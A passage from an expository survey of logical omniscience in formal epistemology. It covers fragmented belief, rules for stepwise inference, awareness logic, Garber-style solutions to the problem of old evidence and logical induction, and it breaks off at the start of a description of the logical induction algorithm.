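The chain argument assumes that a person has a single set of credences covering every sentence in the chain. Elga and Rayo drop this assumption and develop an idea that the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker put forward in the 1980s. In their main example, two people are trying to complete a six-letter English word ending in MT for a crossword. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. One fills in the missing letters and the other is stuck, although she would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in MT. Elga and Rayo conclude that both solvers have the information, but the second cannot access it when filling in the crossword.

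They represent such a person with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation in which she might have to choose with a set of credences. Part of the stuck solver's table looks like this:

| Situation | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Under their rule, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the row for her present situation. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner is the special case whose table has only one row.

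The credences in each row are coherent, but a row can still allow for doubts about logic, because Elga and Rayo treat it as a contingent matter how words like "and" behave. In some possible worlds, people use "and" differently, and the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true while "it is sunny" is false. A row may give weight to such worlds. Competence with "and", "or" and "not" requires only that, in each situation, the row treats these words in the standard way when they combine sentences that the person has in mind. Every obvious step is then respected in some row, but no row has to respect them all. The inequalities in the chain argument belong to different sets of credences, so they cannot be combined to reach a conclusion about any one set.

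In this model, a person reasons by bringing sentences to mind. Professor Moriarty arranges for someone to offer Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson considers the whole sentence but not its parts. He may think it has a fair chance of being true, and at any credence above 0.05 the bet looks like good value. Then he looks at the parts. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. Together these parts imply that it is sunny and windy, which contradicts the middle part. Each time Watson attends to a part, he updates every row of his table on the logical information that has become obvious. By the end, every row gives the sentence a credence of 0, so he turns down the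 bet.

The model can also describe a competent logician who makes a serious mistake. Gottlob Frege understood his logical system but did not realise it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902. According to Elga and Rayo, every simple consequence of his axioms was available to him in some situation. But the consequence that led to the contradiction was available only when he had it in mind, and he did not have it in mind before Russell's letter.

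Letting a single set of credences be incoherent causes problems for choice, though it would be simpler than fragmentation. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. Incoherent credences may give the two descriptions different expected utilities, and a theory that allows this has to explain which description should guide her choice. The limits of memory search are an independent reason to expect fragmentation. Cherniak (1983) argues that a mind organised like ours cannot search its whole memory whenever it needs something, so it needs a small short-term store that it can search quickly, and what reaches that store will differ from one occasion to the next.

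The most serious worry about access tables is that they may explain nothing. If a table has a separate row for every situation, it only lists what the person does in each, and any behaviour will fit some table. The person with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain could be given two rows, each coherent. Elga and Rayo answer that the situations should be fine-grained enough to capture the person's rational dispositions, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. Their condition on competence also helps, because it requires a single row to cover both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" whenever both are on her mind. She is therefore at fault if she pays 70 cents for each of the two bets side by side. This gives the theory some content, provided that we can find out what she has in mind without looking at her mistakes. Sometimes we can, for instance when somebody has just said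 "dreamt" to her. In many other cases, the only evidence that she had not thought of something is that she acted as if she had not.

The condition on competence is too strict in one respect, as Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo. A poker player considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart might assign a credence of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to both. The condition then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", although many people would excuse a player who had not done the arithmetic. Elga and Rayo accept this, regard the condition as a simplification, and expect any realistic account of what is obvious to people to be too messy for a short formula.

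It is also less clear what a person with an access table believes. On Elga and Rayo's account, she believes a statement if her whole table leads her to behave, across many situations, roughly as someone with that belief would. They don't require high credence in every row, because then the stuck solver would not believe that "dreamt" is a word, though she plainly does. High credence in just one row isn't enough either, because then she would believe both that it is a word and that it is not.

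### Rules for the next inference

Another response keeps a single set of credences but does not require it to respect every obvious entailment at every moment. The requirements instead apply to reasoning, which takes time. Skipper and Bjerring measure a person's resources by the number of simple inferences, n, that she can carry out. Suppose that her only rule lets her infer either half of a conjunction. She can infer "A and B" from "(A and B) and (A and B)" in one step, and A from "A and B" in one step. Inferring A from the first sentence takes two steps, so a person who can carry out only one cannot do it. The chain argument fails for such a person because being able to make each of two inferences does not guarantee that she can make both in sequence.

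Skipper and Bjerring's main theorem is that if B follows from A in at most n steps and a person's credence in A is x, then there is a piece of reasoning, at most n steps long, after which her credence in B is at least x. Before she does the reasoning, her credence in B may be anything. For example, suppose she gives a weight of 0.7 to a world where "it is raining" is true but "it is raining or snowing" is not, and 0.3 to a world where neither is true. Her credences in the two sentences are 0.7 and 0. When she infers the second sentence from the first, she adds it to the first world, which keeps its weight, so her credence in the second sentence rises to 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring also prove that a person can become certain of any logical truth that has a proof of at most n steps.

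Skipper and Bjerring place no restrictions on the impossible worlds, so A and B can both be true at an impossible world where "A and B" is not. This means they can't use the normal Bayesian definition of the credence in A on the supposition that B, which is c(A and B) divided by c(B). They instead divide the total weight of the worlds where A and B are both true by the total weight of the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for calculating how far evidence supports a hypothesis, still follows from this definition.

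Counting steps is a rough way to measure difficulty. People find it easier to infer q from "if p then q" and p than to infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q", although each takes one step. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, draws on experiments about how people reason to build logics that track the mental effort of each step. But even an accurate measure of that effort leaves out the work of finding the right steps, since someone who can take fifty steps may use them all on inferences that don't lead to the conclusion.

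Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that Skipper and Bjerring describe only what a person can infer, while rationality is about what people should do. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if nobody ought to do what they cannot do, then an account of what people can infer at least shows what we should not demand of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell people which inferences to make. Someone who drew every conclusion within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities, just as someone who gathered all the evidence within reach would collect mostly useless evidence. This is a reasonable point about trivial conclusions, but Kelly, the hiker near the grizzly cub, could infer in a moment that she is in danger, and a theory of rationality should be able to criticise her if she does not.

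Dogramaci's answer starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with conclusions such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". He takes Harman to mean that people are often permitted to believe what follows from their knowledge but seldom required to. The permission becomes a requirement when a person is, or ought to be, interested in the conclusion and either it follows from what she knows by a simple step or she recognises that it follows. On this account, Kelly must conclude that she is in danger.

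Dogramaci states similar rules for credences. Suppose someone is considering p and q and is less confident of q than of p, but is in a position to know that p is true only if q is. She must use this knowledge to raise her credence in q or lower her credence in p. Under another rule, a detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed a murder, but has a credence of 0.6 in each one's guilt, must revise the two credences so that they add up to 1. Dogramaci specifies how people should revise their credences, not just what the result should be, because a person could reach acceptable credences by a bizarre, irrational train of thought.

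These rules avoid the chain argument because they apply only to statements that a person is considering or ought to consider, and only when she is in a position to know how those statements are connected. Dogramaci assumes that people are in a position to know what follows by a simple step, but not remote consequences for which they have no proof. The rules therefore allow the student to have doubts, but they don't allow this for someone who has a finished proof in front of her and can follow it.

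Interest in a conclusion may or may not extend to the steps that lead to it, and there is a problem either way. Suppose that a doctor ought to be interested in whether two drugs are safe together, and that the answer follows from what she knows in six simple steps. If she ought therefore to be interested in each step, she is required to take all six in turn. But by the same reasoning, anyone with an interest in Fermat's Last Theorem would have to work through a proof of it, which is too much to demand. If the interest does not extend to the steps, the rules allow the doctor not to work out the answer, even though she seems to be at fault if she doesn't. The best reply is probably that she must take a step only if she could be expected to see that it might lead to the answer. Dogramaci does not develop such a condition. He also gives examples of a "simple consequence" without defining the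 term, and he notes that philosophers have no accepted analysis of what it is to be in a position to know something.

Rules of this kind are compatible with fragmented belief. Elga and Rayo say their model could help formulate rules for reasoning over time, and Dogramaci expects the correct theory to include both such rules and fragmented belief.

### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Epistemic logicians have usually dealt with omniscience by separating what a person knows explicitly from what her information merely implies. Halpern and Pucella discuss several ways to do this in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The most direct is to list the sentences a person knows. Such a list can represent any pattern of knowledge and ignorance, but it does not explain why it contains those sentences.

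Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is knowledge as Hintikka first defined it, closed under entailment. Explicit knowledge is the part of it that the person is aware of. In the simplest version, a person is aware of a statement if they can entertain it at the moment, whether or not they think it is true. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give the example of a woman reading a cookbook who is not thinking about her smartphone. She knows the phone's colour implicitly, and comes to know it explicitly when someone asks.

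Kubono and Tojo argue that this definition credits people with too much. They imagine two students who sit a geometry exam with the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The answer is yes, and the proof relies on three facts that both students have learned:

1. In a triangle with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, the sides are in the ratio 1 : √3 : 2.
2. An exterior angle of a triangle is equal to the sum of the two interior angles that are not next to it.
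3. The angles opposite equal sides are equal.

The first student has all three facts in mind and finds the answer. The second student does not think of the fact about exterior angles, so she gets stuck halfway through. Yet she implicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, because this follows from what she has learned, and she is aware of the statement because it is in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, even though she cannot work it out.

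Kubono and Tojo correct this by changing which possibilities a person has to rule out. She cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in statements she is not aware of. The second student is not aware of the intermediate result that the exterior-angle fact would give her, so she cannot tell the actual world from one where this result is false and x is still 30 degrees. At that world, her information would not rule out a third, where x is some other angle. To know explicitly that x is 30 degrees, she would have to be aware of the statement, and it would have to be true at every world reachable by any number of such moves. It is false at the third world, so she does not explicitly know it.

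This gives the right verdict about the exam, but not about the student with the truth table. In Kubono and Tojo's logic, awareness of a sentence depends on the basic statements it is built from, so a person who is aware of p and q is aware of every sentence built from them. Peirce's Law is true at every world, so the student knows it explicitly as soon as she is aware of p and q. Like Kubyshkina and Petrolo's account of ignorance, this logic can describe a person who has not thought of something, but not one who has thought of everything relevant and has not yet drawn the conclusion.

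Kubono and Tojo recognise this limit and leave such cases to other theories. Their example is a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many lines of play to search. Awareness could be restricted to sentences whose truth the person has had time to work out, but then the logic merely records what she has worked out. Another option, which Halpern and Pucella also discuss, is algorithmic knowledge, where a person explicitly knows whatever some procedure available to her confirms. A player who always looks three moves ahead would then know about a checkmate in three moves but not about one in five. This is closer to the student's situation, because her truth table is a procedure she has not finished. However, the definition also allows a procedure that never confirms anything, so it needs a separate account of which procedures a competent reasoner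 should have.

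## How should credences change when a consequence is discovered?

When the student completes her truth table, she becomes certain of Peirce's Law and can leave most of her other credences alone. Other such discoveries have wider effects. A physicist who works out that a new theory implies a well-known fact usually becomes more confident in the theory without making a new observation, a change that standard Bayesian theory cannot describe.

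### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised that the pull of the other planets could not account for all of this movement. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) gives the unexplained part as 45 arcseconds per century, plus or minus 5, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his general theory of relativity implied a shift of 43 arcseconds per century, and physicists have regarded this result as strong support for the theory ever since.

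The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians cannot explain this support. Let h be Einstein's theory and e the movement of Mercury's perihelion, and write P(h | e) for the credence in h on the supposition that e is true. Glymour's argument then runs:

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).
2. Physicists in 1915 already knew e, so P(e) = 1.
3. Anyone who is certain of e is also certain of it on the supposition that h is true, so P(e | h) = 1.
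4. Therefore P(h | e) = P(h), and e gives h no support.

A physicist who starts with a credence of 0.2 in the theory stays at 0.2. Slight uncertainty about the observation makes little difference. If P(e) is 0.999, then P(h | e) can be at most 0.2/0.999, or about 0.2002. Mercury is not the only case. Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established, and Copernicus relied on observations astronomers had made over many centuries.

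Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two problems. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for a physicist who has known both the theory and the fact for years. A common answer is that learning the fact would have raised her confidence if she had not already known it. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that it is often unclear what she would have believed in that case, because the fact is connected to much else that she knows, and without it the theory might not exist. The second problem is why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, when he discovered that his theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. The common answer does not explain this, because it only describes what would have happened if he had not known about the orbit.

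### Two models of logical learning

Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his theory entails e, which is distinct from learning e. If a scientist designs a theory to fit a known fact, her initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit, so the fact gives her no further reason for confidence. The puzzling cases are those where she discovers the connection later, which a logically omniscient reasoner could never do. If Garber is right, assuming omniscience prevents Bayesian theory from describing some of the best-known examples of learning from experience. Bayesians had generally accepted this assumption as a harmless idealization.

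A Bayesian therefore needs a rule for changing credences after a logical discovery. One candidate, which Garber calls the evolving probability model and traces to the statistician I. J. Good, treats coherence as a goal that a person approaches as she learns more logic. When she learns that h entails e, she sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts her other credences to make them as coherent as she can. Garber has three objections:

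- The model does not settle what happens to h. Suppose that her credence is 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e". These must become equal, but she can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4 or raise both to 0.6.
- It has separate rules for logical and empirical learning. Like Hacking, Garber thinks the two should work alike. He sees nothing more irrational in not knowing the first prime number above a million than in not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.
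- It does not solve the problem of old evidence. If she is already certain of e, then P(e | h) is already 1, and the model tells her to change nothing.

The last objection is the most serious, because it applies to exactly the cases that a theory of logical learning was supposed to explain.

The other candidate is conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning from observation. Her new credence in any statement is her old credence in it conditional on what she has learned. After discovering that h entails e, her credence in h should therefore be her old P(h | "h entails e"). This rule gives a definite answer and treats logical discoveries the same way as observations. However, it seems to conflict with coherence, which requires her to have credence 1 in any true statement of entailment from the start. Learning such a statement would then change none of her credences.

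### Garber's language

Garber avoids the conflict by limiting what the credences cover. He compares his version of Bayesianism to a pocket calculator that a scientist uses for one problem at a time, in contrast to a robot that processes the whole of science. The construction has five steps:

1. Choose a language that contains only the hypotheses and evidence statements relevant to the problem, together with whatever one can build from them using "and", "or" and "not".
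2. Treat each of these basic statements as a unit with no internal structure. The letter h may stand for Einstein's field equations, but the calculation ignores what they contain.
3. Add "h entails e" as another basic statement, also without structure.
4. Count every way of assigning truth and falsity to the basic statements as a possible world. With h, e and "h entails e" there are eight.
5. Impose a condition called K*, which is that P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

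Garber's condition K* ensures that a person can draw the obvious conclusion from an entailment, because it gives no weight to the world where h is true, h entails e and e is false. At some of the seven remaining worlds, "h entails e" is false, so she can doubt that h entails e without facing a sure loss, even if it does. Pettigrew's theory also allows this doubt, but his worlds depend on what the person has ruled out, while Garber's depend on how she has set up the problem.

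Garber then proves that this works for a much larger language, with infinitely many basic statements and an entailment statement for every pair of their combinations. Some coherent set of credences satisfies K* and gives every entailment statement a value strictly between 0 and 1, except for statements that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0. In another theorem he also assumes that the person is certain of e. Leaving aside some special cases, such as a contradictory e, one can choose any credences between 0 and 1 for h and for "h entails e". There are then infinitely many coherent ways to assign the remaining credences so that learning the entailment raises the credence in h.

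Here is an example. A physicist is certain of e and has a credence of 0.2 in h. She has not done the calculation, but she thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that h entails e if h is true, and 0.1 if h is false. Her credences are:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| h is false | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |

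She does the calculation and finds that h entails e. Only the first column remains possible, so her credence in h rises to 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If she had found that h does not entail e, that credence would have fallen to 0.10/0.82, or about 0.12. Her credence in e is 1 throughout.

### How much logic is left?

K* puts very few constraints on entailment. As Garber notes, it would hold even if "h entails e" meant "h and e". It also does not require a person who is certain that h entails e, and that e entails a further statement f, to be certain that h entails f. One can add such rules, but each leaves less room for uncertainty and moves the theory closer to omniscience. One tempting rule would undo the solution by requiring a person to be certain that h entails e whenever she is certain that either h is false or e is true. Anyone who already knows e is certain of this, so she would have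 to be certain of the entailment before doing any calculation.

The construction also keeps some omniscience, because the person must still be certain of every tautology in her chosen language. If that language contains p and q, the student must be certain of Peirce's Law before she draws up the table. She can doubt it only if a single letter represents the whole law. According to Howson, the philosopher Ellery Eells found it anomalous that a person must be certain of one statement because of its form, while she may doubt an entailment between two others related in the same way. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

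Garber replies to a similar worry by distinguishing truth from validity. A person can be certain that "if A then B" is true without being certain that it is true because of its logical form. This removes the formal contradiction, but it does not help the student, who doubts whether Peirce's Law is true at all. Garber's theory works best for the cases he meant it for, in which connecting a theory to an observation takes real calculation. It does not describe how people reason with "and", "or" and "if".

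### When does the discovery raise confidence?

The physicist's credence rose because she thought the entailment more probable if h was true than if h was false. If we swap the 0.5 and the 0.1, the same discovery lowers her credence in h to about 0.05, and if the two numbers are equal, it changes nothing. Garber shows that this comparison always determines whether credence rises, falls or stays the same. He admits he could not find an illuminating description of when it rises. Discovering that an arbitrary hypothesis in biology entails Kepler's laws, for example, would not raise credence in that hypothesis.

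*Bayesianism with a Human Face* (Jeffrey, 1983) gives the hypothetical example of a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light as it leaves a massive body. This discovery should lower our credence in the theory, because a theory of acupuncture that implies facts about starlight probably implies everything, and only an inconsistent theory does that.

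Jeffrey looked for assumptions that would guarantee a rise in more ordinary cases. He thinks that Newton, before he knew the details of the tides, hoped to show that his theory implied the truth about them, whatever it was. Jeffrey proves, with help from several colleagues, that a person will take such a discovery to support her theory if two conditions hold:

1. She is not already certain that the theory implies nothing false about the tides.
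2. Learning that the theory implies something about the tides, without learning what, would not make her more doubtful of it.

For example, suppose her credence in the theory is 0.2. She has a credence of 0.2 that it implies the truth about the tides, 0.3 that it implies something false about them, and 0.5 that it implies nothing about them. The second condition requires her credence in the theory, given that it implies something about the tides, to be at least 0.2. Her credence that the theory is true and implies something about them must therefore be at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since a true theory implies nothing false, this is also her credence that the theory is true and implies the truth about the tides. If she learns that it does imply the truth, her credence in the theory rises to at least 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

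The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is hard to defend. Sprenger reports an objection from the philosopher John Earman. If a person thinks the theory is as likely to imply something false about the tides as to imply the truth, the condition requires her credence in the theory to at least double when she learns that it implies the truth. The condition therefore cannot hold if her credence starts above 0.5, yet it would be odd if old evidence could support only improbable theories.

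Sprenger also thinks Jeffrey confuses a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. Scientists are right to pursue theories that make definite predictions. But if someone learns only that a theory makes a definite prediction about the tides, she learns of another way it could be wrong, which would usually make her less confident in it. Newton may have thought that only a roughly correct theory would imply anything about the tides, in which case his confidence could have held steady. But that situation seems too special to support a general solution.

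Earman instead assumed that h is more probable if it entails e than if it entails neither e nor its negation. If h entails the negation of e, then h is false, because e is true. A person's overall credence in h is a weighted average of her credences in these three cases, so it must rise when she learns that h entails e, the case in which h is most probable. This assumption is more plausible than Jeffrey's, but Sprenger objects that it is very close to the conclusion it is supposed to prove.

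### Imagining that the fact is unknown

Sprenger's own solution starts from the credences that a scientist would have if she did not know e. It makes three assumptions about them:

1. If h is true and entails e, she is certain of e.
2. If h is false, it makes no difference to her credence in e whether h entails it.
3. Let the odds on a statement be its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The odds on "h entails e" if h is true, divided by the odds on it if h is false, are greater than the probability of e if h is true but does not entail e.

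The third assumption is easy to satisfy in ordinary cases, though it looks obscure. If the scientist thinks h is just as likely to entail e whether h is true or false, the ratio of the odds is 1, and the assumption requires only that she would not be certain of e if h were true and did not entail it. Given the first two assumptions, the third is also necessary and sufficient for e and the entailment together to support h more than e does alone.

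Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis h, and gives a probability of 0.3 to h entailing e, whether or not h is true. She gives e a probability of 1 if h is true and entails it, and 0.1 otherwise. If she learns only e, her credence in h rises to 0.48, because h might entail e. If she then learns that h does entail e, her credence in h rises to 0.71.

One objection is that Einstein did know about Mercury's anomaly. It is hard to say what a physicist in 1915 would have believed without this knowledge, since the anomaly had influenced half a century of other research. Even if we knew, the calculation would describe how an imaginary scientist would change her mind. As her credence in e gets close to 1, the third assumption also turns back into Garber's requirement that the entailment be more probable if h is true.

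However, the calculation can help explain why Garber's requirement is often reasonable. Suppose a real physicist has the credences that the imaginary scientist has after learning e. She gives "h entails e" a probability of 0.81 if h is true and still 0.3 if h is false. The probabilities differ because e would have been surprising if h were true and did not entail it. Once she knows that e happened, she should think that h, if true, probably accounts for it. This reasoning applies to a surprising fact in the theory's own field. It doesn't help the theory of acupuncture, because there the entailment is a sign that the theory is inconsistent.

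Scientific theories seldom entail observations on their own, and later versions of Garber's approach allow looser connections. Sprenger extends his result to cases where h makes e highly probable but not certain. *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) replaces entailment with explanation and does not assume that e is certain. As Howson describes the proposal, it concerns two statements, that h satisfactorily explains e and that h's nearest competitor does. If these statements satisfy four conditions, learning the first raises the credence in h.

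Credence in h will rise, for instance, if h is always more probable when it explains e than when it does not, whether or not its competitor explains e. This condition is easy to accept when only one of the two theories explains e. It is less clear that h is more probable when both explain e than when neither does, because the competitor's success counts against h. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both this solution and Sprenger's are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

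### The fact or the discovery?

Howson rejects the whole approach. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity, but on Garber's account the support came from learning a logical relation. Claims about entailment translate into claims about whole numbers, and Howson finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity.

He prefers an older form of Bayesianism in which P(e | h) measures how strongly h supports e, regardless of who already knows e. Evidence then multiplies the odds on a theory by how many times more probable it is under that theory than under its rivals. General relativity predicted the observed movement of Mercury's perihelion, while the older theory made it extremely improbable. If the observation was, say, 10,000 times more probable under general relativity, then even starting odds of 1 to 99 would become about 101 to 1.

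The starting odds still matter. For example, one could hypothesize that most of the Moon is made of green cheese and that 100 coin tosses gave exactly the number of heads observed. This hypothesis predicts the result perfectly, but nobody should believe it. Howson argues that the simplicity and unity of general relativity justify a starting probability that is not negligible. He does not specify the exact value, which he argues does not matter because the evidence is so strong.

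This explains well why Mercury's orbit is evidence for the theory, but not what changed in 1915. Einstein could not use the fact that his theory predicted the right value until he had done the calculation. Howson accepts that this discovery was almost certainly the immediate cause of the increased confidence, and he describes how an ideal reasoner would respond when told about the entailment. Garber asks how to represent the step of finding out. It is also not so strange for a calculation to affect confidence in a theory of gravity. If Einstein had got 430 arcseconds, the calculation would have counted heavily against his theory, even though the astronomers' observations would have been the same.

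Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, argue that the support comes from a different discovery, when people become more confident that a theory is the only way to account for the known facts. If a person is certain of the evidence e and becomes certain that e could be true only if the theory h is, she must also be certain of h. Learning that h entails e supports h less, because other theories may entail e too. Their account fits the case of Mercury, where earlier theories had failed for half a century to explain the anomaly. But it is hard to know that nobody will ever think of another explanation, so a person's confidence that a theory is the only one possible may depend on how many alternatives she has imagined.

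Fleisher (2023), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, argues that fragmented belief gives the best solution. In a model like Elga and Rayo's, a physicist could be certain about Mercury's orbit when asked about it but fail to use this knowledge when she considers a new theory of gravity. Bringing the fact to mind could change her credence in the theory. This would explain a lapse of attention well, but Einstein's case seems harder, because having both the theory and the orbit in mind would not have given him the figure of 43 arcseconds without the calculation.

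Before publishing his book, Glymour knew of Garber's solution and thought it partly right. He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he considered the resulting change in credence the least interesting part. Garber replies that connections of the kind Glymour had in mind are too easy to find. With a suitable extra assumption, one can link an equation in physics to data from a sociological survey. We need a person's credences to explain why she should take some connections seriously and ignore others.

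This reply makes the initial credences important, but Garber's theory places few constraints on them. The physicist in the example began with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 for an entailment she had not checked. Coherence and K* would have allowed almost any other numbers. Theories such as logical induction address the separate problem of choosing them well.

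## Can a claim have a sensible probability before it is proved or refuted?

Someone picks a random odd number with 1,000 digits, shows it to a mathematician and asks how likely it is to be prime. A whole number above 1 is prime if it is divisible only by 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. The answer follows from what she already knows, so the probability axioms require her credence to be 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is composite. In practice, she can give a better answer, a probability between 0 and 1.

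By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers with 1,000 digits, ln N is about 2,300. None of the even ones are prime, so about 1 in 1,150 of the odd ones are. That is a sensible starting credence for someone who wonders whether a particular odd 1,000-digit number is prime. If she then finds that 3, 5 and 7 do not divide the number, she should raise her credence to about 1 in 526, because primes are more common among numbers that pass this check.

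A test named after Gary Miller and Michael Rabin takes her much further. To test an odd number n:

1. Subtract 1 from n and halve the result until it is odd. Call this odd number d.
2. Choose a whole number a at random from 1 to n − 1 and find the remainder on dividing aᵈ by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes.
3. Otherwise, square the remainder, divide by n and take the new remainder. Do this up to one time fewer than the number of halvings in step 1. If n − 1 appears, n passes.
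4. If it never appears, n is composite.

For n = 13, halving 12 twice gives 3. With a = 2, the first remainder is 2³ = 8. Squaring it gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13, so 13 passes. For n = 15, halving 14 once gives 7, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Since 8 is neither 1 nor 14 and there are no squarings to do, 15 is composite.

A prime passes whatever the choice of a, while a large composite number passes with probability at most 1/4. By Bayes' theorem, each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4:

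| Tests passed | Odds that the number is prime, at least | Credence, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,150 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 912 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 950 million to 1 | 99.999999% |

The mathematician would be foolish to bet at the same odds after ten passes as before the first, even though she has made no new observation of the world. Her random choices of a are not by themselves evidence about whether the number is prime, and the rest of the test is arithmetic.

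### Probabilities that change with thought

I. J. Good, whose evolving probability model Garber criticised, later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought or calculation alone. In his chess example, a program's estimate of its chances changes as it examines more moves, although the pieces have not moved. The concept describes the mathematician's situation well, but it does not determine which credence she should hold at each stage. She got her numbers from two theorems about primes, and few mathematical questions have such theorems.

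In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed making probabilities relative to limited deductive resources. Roughly, a person works with a finite set of sentences, and her credences have to respect only the logical connections she can establish within it. The mathematician's set might include the theorem about the density of primes and the results of her ten tests, but not the long calculation that would settle the matter. If she enlarges the set, her credences may have to change. A long chain of obvious steps does not bring back logical omniscience, because it soon leads outside the set. The drawback is that whether her credences count as coherent depends on which sentences she includes.

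Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the standard axioms. They accept that credences like the mathematician's are incoherent, and they measure the incoherence by comparing the loss an opponent can guarantee with the size of the bets. One version divides the loss by the total that both sides stake. The person with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain loses 40 cents on two one-dollar bets, for a score of 0.2. The student with doubts about Peirce's Law loses 40 cents on one bet, for a score of 0.4.

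A measure of this kind usefully distinguishes small errors from large ones, which the word "incoherent" does not do. But it ranks the student below the person with the credences about rain, although only the latter can see her mistake without further work. The mathematician also cannot calculate her own score without first settling whether the number is prime. If her credence that it is prime is 0.999, her score is 0.001 if it is prime and 0.999 if it is composite.

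### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, looked for a general standard for credences in unproved statements. They observe that Hacking's approach leaves open how confident a person should be in a consequence before she has proved it. Their standard applies to a reasoner who revises her credences every day, forever. It has four parts:

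- A deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. The price is the reasoner's credence. A share is a one-dollar bet on the sentence, which she will buy or sell at that price, as in the Dutch book argument.
- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
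- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of truth and falsity to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved by that day true.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, measured by the value of its holdings across all days and all worlds plausible at the time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits her prices.

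For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5. From then on, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and that A costs 20 cents and B costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the purchase while the prices stay the same.

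This standard is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, because the opponent has limited computing power and the reasoner fails only if her losses grow without limit. The mathematician may lose some money to someone who has already factorised her number, but she must not lose unlimited amounts to a strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that, for every deductive process, some program meets this standard. This is difficult because the program must set each day's prices to keep traders from exploiting them, while what the traders do depends on those prices.

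Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at or above it therefore profits at every price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

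The algorithm has three components:

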